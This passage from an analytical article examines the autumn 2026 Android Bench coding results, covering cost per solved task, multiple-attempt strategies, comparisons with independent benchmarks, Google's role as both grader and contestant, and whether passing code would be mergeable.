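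OpenAI may have cut Sol's price, the model may use the cache unusually well, or Google's accounting may contain an error. Google cautions that prices change often and that its token counts may miss savings from caching, so small cost differences aren't worth much attention. The July software change, together with any price changes, more than tripled the cost of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

However, even a large error in Sol's published cost would not erase its advantage. Its real cost would have to be 3.7 times the published figure to match Argon's cost per solved task, and more than 11 times to match Sonnet's.

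### Five cheap tries or one expensive one

A developer could use the savings from a cheap model to run it several times. In five tries at each task, GPT-6.1 Sol passed 13 of the 30 tasks at least once. Sonnet 5.5 passed 15, but five full runs of Sol cost $497.50, less than a third of the price of one full run of Sonnet.

Comparing several runs of Sol with one run of Sonnet is fairer. The figures below for two to four runs are averages over every way of choosing that many of Sol's five results for each task.

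| Model | Tries at each task | Tasks passed at least once | Total cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 | 8.8 | 99.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 | 10.8 | 199.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 | 11.9 | 298.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 12.6 | 398.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 | 13.0 | 497.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 | 12.0 | 1,574.9 |

Three tries by Sol solve about as many tasks as one by Sonnet, at a fifth of the cost. Even if Sol cost three times as much as Google reports, five tries would be slightly cheaper than one by Sonnet. They would take longer (133 hours in total, compared with 71) unless the developer ran them at the same time.

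Counting tasks passed at least once also narrows the gap between Argon and the leaders. Sonnet and Opus each passed 15 tasks, Sol 13, Argon and Fable 12, and Astra 11. But Argon passed only two of its 12 on every try, compared with eight of 15 for Opus, so inconsistency was much of its problem. A developer could make up for some of that by running Argon repeatedly, although using Sol would be cheaper.

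This argument only holds if someone can tell which attempt worked. Google's hidden tests do this in the benchmark. A developer who picks one of five versions of an app at random gets only Sol's average pass rate of 29.3%, after paying five times as much as for a single attempt.

Picking the right attempt can be hard. Google reports that failed attempts often look finished, with screens that appear correctly and buttons that work, and that the remaining faults are the kind a senior engineer would catch in a code review. In one example, Astra rebuilt Signal's profile screen, but rotating the phone erased anything the user had typed, a fault that a reviewer could easily have missed by not rotating the phone.

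The value of a cheap model therefore depends on the cost of checking each attempt. If a reviewer always recognises a correct solution and spends the same time on every attempt, Sol costs less per accepted solution when each review costs less than about $132. Above that, Sonnet is cheaper, because more of its attempts pass and the reviewer reads fewer failures. For an engineer whose time costs $65 an hour, the break-even point is about two hours per review.

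Checking a small feature with good automated tests might take much less time than that, which would favour Sol. Checking Bitwarden's move to Navigation 3 could take far longer, but neither model has produced a correct version.

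## How the result compares with other evidence on AI coding

Other tests from autumn 2026 also put Gemini 4 Argon behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They support Claude Sonnet 5.5's first place less strongly, because Claude Opus 5.5 scored slightly higher in the broadest independent comparison.

### What the makers published

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reports that the model scored 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks done from a command line, compared with 10.3% for Claude Sonnet 5. On Android Bench, Sonnet 5.5 scored 40.0% and Sonnet 5 scored 6.7%. The two tests have different scales, but the newer model scored about six or seven times as high on both, so the improvement isn't limited to Android.

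Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits* that Sonnet 5.5 also beat Anthropic's flagship on an agentic coding test, in which the model works with tools over many steps. Anthropic still recommends Opus 5.5 for complex work that needs careful judgement. It describes Sonnet as strongest at well-scoped everyday tasks and bug fixes, and says it has "a sharp eye for design".

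The October results fit Anthropic's description fairly well. Sonnet passed five more runs than Opus on Food Vibes, where the agent works from pictures of a design, while Opus passed three more migrations than Sonnet. Differences this small could be due to chance.

OpenAI's main claim in *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* is that the model nearly matches GPT-6 Astra on agentic coding at a fifth of the price per token. Google's results support this, with 44 passes for Sol and 42 for Astra, although Sol ran at the higher effort setting.

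Google announced Argon on 30 September. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented it as a model for "real-world coding", office work and cyber defence. According to 凤凰网's *谷歌发布旗舰AI模型Gemini 4 Argon 内部质疑编程实战表现* (2026), Google said Argon led on several benchmarks and beat Astra on one that measures cybersecurity skills. A security test is weak evidence of how well a model builds apps. Android Bench is much closer to ordinary coding, and Argon had ten fewer passes than Astra on it.

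Scores from different companies are hard to compare because each company chooses how to run the test. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) charts two sets of results for the same Claude models on an older version of Terminal-Bench (2.1).

| Model | Score reported by OpenAI (%) | Score with Anthropic's choice of agent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 84.3 | 88.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4 | 84.3 |
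| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9 | 82.7 |

Anthropic used mini-swe-agent, and all three of its models scored higher in its own figures than in OpenAI's. Mythos 5 tied with GPT-5.6 Luna in OpenAI's figures, but in Anthropic's it tied with GPT-5.5, which was 3.7 points higher. This could happen without either company doing anything improper, but a gap of three or four points between two companies' announcements isn't good evidence that one model is better.

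### What independent testers found

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests other companies' models, released version 5 of its Intelligence Index the day after Google's October update. The index combines nine tests, and coding counts for a quarter of the score. FrontierCode 2.0, a test of changes to real software projects, contributes 15% and Terminal-Bench 4.0 contributes 10%. The other tests cover office work, science, and general knowledge and reasoning.

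| Model | Intelligence Index v5 | Effort | Android Bench pass rate (%) | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | max | 37.3 | max |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | max | 28.0 | high |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | max | 29.3 | max |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | high | 21.3 | high |

The only difference in order is that Astra is ahead of Sol in the index and behind it on Android Bench. Astra's lower effort setting on Android Bench could explain the difference, or it could be chance, since Sol led by only two passes.

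Anthropic and OpenAI models hold the top five places in the index and Argon is sixth, as in Google's October table. The exact match is partly a coincidence, because the gaps just above Argon on Android Bench are too small to be reliable and three-quarters of the index is unrelated to coding.

Sonnet 5.5 scored 56 on the version of the index in use in late September, according to a summary accompanying Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026). That put it second, two points behind Opus 5.5. On Android Bench, Sonnet finished ahead of Opus by four passes in 150 runs. The two results suggest that the models are close and that their order depends on the work.

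FrontierCode 2.0 is a better comparison for coding than the whole index. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built it from 132 tasks in real open-source projects. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reported scores for four models that are also on Android Bench.

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 (%) | Android Bench 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 28 | 17.3 |
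| Gemini 4 Argon | 25.7 | 21.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 25.5 | 24.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 25.2 | 10.7 |

With 132 tasks, the standard error of a score near 26% could be as high as 3.8 points, so FrontierCode doesn't separate these four models. Android Bench does separate Argon from Luna, which had half as many passes. Task length may be the reason, since Luna's runs on Android Bench averaged 53.2% complete. Luna also ran at default effort there.

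DeepSeek's model scored 32 on the whole index, 18 points below Argon, but did at least as well as Argon on FrontierCode. Argon's lead must therefore come from other parts of the index. Either DeepSeek's model is unusually good at coding for its general ability, or Argon is unusually weak at it. Luna's score makes the second explanation more plausible, since Luna is a very cheap model and Argon is Google's flagship.

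On Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, GPT-6.1 Sol scored two points below Astra at max effort but one point above it at xhigh, the next setting down. Max effort may therefore have lowered Sol's Android Bench score by a few points as well, though the tasks are different and Google hasn't published a run at xhigh.

On the same index, GPT-6.1 Sol scores only three points above GPT-6 Sol when both run at max effort. It gained 12 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, much closer to its 11-point gain on Android Bench. Some of the Android Bench gain could come from extra effort, though, because Google's results for GPT-6 Sol had no effort label.

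On both Android Bench and *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), another coding benchmark, an Anthropic model came first, an OpenAI model cost far less, and their margins overlapped. In DeepSWE's June results, Claude Fable 5 at max effort passed 70% of 113 tasks, with a margin of 4 points either way, at $21.63 per task. GPT-5.5 at xhigh passed 67%, with a margin of 6 points, at $7.23.

Version 1.1 of DeepSWE also removed *flaky* tests, which can pass or fail on the same code, from some tasks. The models' pass rates and order changed little. That is mildly reassuring about Android Bench, where some of the eight tasks that no model has passed may have faulty tests. But one faulty test matters more in Android Bench, which has 30 tasks, than in DeepSWE, which has 113.

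### Outside evidence on cost

OpenAI's prices and the results from Artificial Analysis make GPT-6.1 Sol's low cost of $99.5 per full benchmark run believable. Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. The price of cached input fell by three quarters, from $0.40 to $0.10 per million tokens. For an agent that rereads 50,000 cached tokens at each of 215 steps, that input would now cost $1.08 instead of $4.30.

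Artificial Analysis measured an average cost per task of $0.72 for Sol at max effort and $3.26 for Astra, so Sol cost 22% as much, compared with 26% on Android Bench. It was also 31% cheaper per task than GPT-6 Sol, despite writing more.

Anthropic charges the same price per token for Sonnet 5.5 as for Sonnet 5 and says the new model costs up to 30% less per task because it typically needs far fewer tokens. But on Android Bench, a full run with Sonnet 5.5 cost 5.6 times as much as one with Sonnet 5, and Artificial Analysis found that Sonnet 5.5 used more output tokens per task than any other model it had measured.

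The most likely explanation is the effort setting. Anthropic's claim is about "most work", while Google ran the model at max effort on tasks that would take a developer days. A developer who runs a large migration at max effort expecting a 30% saving could pay more than planned.

### What Google employees told Bloomberg

IT Home's story about the October table, which ran on 凤凰网, repeated a claim that Argon struggled with some programming tasks, but attributed it only to inside information. The claim came from a Bloomberg report of 30 September, as *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) shows.

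People with direct knowledge of the work told Bloomberg that Gemini 4 did well on widely used benchmarks but less well when employees used it for their jobs, according to 凤凰网. Some employees thought that Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra were improving faster, and that Gemini 4 would be behind them in some areas even at its best. Others thought Google had caught up.

鲍, in *追求“跑分”但“实测”平平，谷歌“新旗舰”Gemini 4被内部员工质疑*, gives more details from the same report. One person said the model was weak at designing front ends, the parts of an app or website that people see and use. Two people said it seemed to suffer from *benchmaxxing*, improving a model's test scores at the expense of its usefulness. The report also included praise for Argon's video handling and security skills.

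Google called the claims about weak coding inaccurate. It referred Bloomberg to a conference the week before, where Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, had expressed confidence in the team and said that Google was at the frontier. He spoke before the report came out, so his remarks could hardly answer its details. An employee familiar with the model's development gave a stronger reply, saying that Google had tested the model rigorously and denying that it did badly on messy, real-world coding.

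This testimony comes mostly from anonymous sources, and the published accounts don't include tasks that others could repeat. Few outsiders could check it at the time, because Google first gave the model to a small group of cybersecurity partners. The sources had seen the model used for real work, so they may have had better information than any benchmark provides, but they may also have remembered its worst failures.

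The October results overlap with the testimony on one point, the complaint about front-end design, because many of Argon's failures on Food Vibes were probably faults of appearance. But Food Vibes measures how closely an agent reproduces a design it was given, and the complaint may have been about designs the model came up with itself.

Android Bench can't settle whether Argon is behind Fable and Astra, because both leads could be luck.

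Argon's results on Android Bench and FrontierCode, both private tests, were poor for a flagship. This is consistent with benchmaxxing, since a model trained too heavily for public tests should do worse on private ones. But the results don't establish it, because a model that is bad at long or difficult coding tasks could have the same results. Comparing public and private tests of the same kind of work would distinguish the two explanations.

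### Google as examiner and contestant

Google chose the tasks, graded the runs and entered its own models. Its Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the first table in March by 5.8 points, but with only 100 tasks, the standard error of that gap could have been as high as 6.5 points. The lead is therefore weak evidence of favouritism, and GPT-5.5 had overtaken Gemini by early May.

Argon's sixth place in October is good evidence against the simplest suspicion, that Google built a test its own models were bound to win. Google also published the result in full, although it brought bad press less than a month after the model's launch.

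A poor result is much weaker evidence that the test is neutral. If the grading had added five points to every Gemini score, Argon's score without that bias would have been about 16%, and it would still have been sixth. A bias could also change the order of Google's rivals without helping Google. For instance, using Food Vibes for nine of the 30 tasks favoured Sonnet over GPT-6.1 Sol.

Google's choices could also have hurt its own models. For example, the Antigravity SDK could have caused the Gemini models' shared failure on Signal's move to Kotlin.

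Outside tests provide a rough check on whether Android Bench favours Gemini. If it does, Argon should do better on Android Bench than elsewhere. Argon came sixth on both Android Bench and the Intelligence Index, which suggests no large bias. On FrontierCode, however, it was level with Luna and DeepSeek's model, both of which it beat on Android Bench.

A mild bias could produce that pattern, but there are also innocent explanations. Google develops Android, so its models may be better at Android than at other programming. Google also ran Luna at default effort and DeepSeek's model at high effort, while DeepSeek's FrontierCode score came from max effort.

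The best remedy would be for someone outside Google to run the private tasks. With FrontierCode, for example, Cognition keeps the tasks private, and Artificial Analysis, which has no model in the ranking, includes the test in its index.

### Would a developer accept the code?

A pass on Android Bench means the app compiled, worked and looked right in Google's checks. A developer who has to maintain the app may still not want the code, which might be hard to read, duplicate something already in the project, or change files unrelated to the task.

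Cognition designed FrontierCode around this problem. As 杨 explains, when Cognition introduced the first version in June, it argued that ordinary benchmarks check only whether code runs. Project maintainers also consider whether a change stays within scope, matches the style of the existing code and risks breaking something else. FrontierCode 2.0 therefore grades each change on whether a maintainer would merge it, and a change that fails any essential check scores zero.

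Argon's 25.7% is equivalent to about 34 mergeable changes out of 132. Some of the failed changes presumably didn't work, so the result doesn't mean maintainers would reject three-quarters of its working code. Converting an Android Bench pass rate into a rate of usable code would require knowing how often maintainers reject changes that pass the tests.

If maintainers rejected some of the passing runs, every model's score would fall, but the order would change only if the rejections affected some models more than others. If they rejected a quarter of each model's passes, Sonnet 5.5 would fall from 40% to 30% and Argon from 21.3% to 16%. Argon would tie Sonnet if they rejected 28 of Sonnet's 60 passes and none of Argon's 32, but that is hard to imagine. Rejecting four more of Sonnet's passes than of Opus 5.5's would erase Sonnet's lead, so a review of the code could easily change which model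 ranks first.

Google's checks cover some of what a maintainer would look for, such as whether the app's old functions still work. But because agents can arrange the code as they like, the code from two passing runs can differ greatly in how easy it is to maintain.

FrontierCode's standard applies most directly to the 20 Android Bench tasks that start from open-source apps, because those apps have maintainers and established conventions. A maintainer might refuse to review a change as large as Bitwarden's move to Navigation 3 all at once, even if the code were perfect. The standard applies less directly to Food Vibes, where the agent builds large parts of the app from scratch and has less existing code to match.

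Android Bench can also be stricter than a maintainer. It fails a run for a single fault, whereas a maintainer who liked the rest of the change could ask for a correction. When Claude Opus 5 left out Bitwarden's closing animations, for example, a reviewer could have asked the model to add them. Google's pass rate doesn't show how often one round of comments would be enough to fix a failed change.
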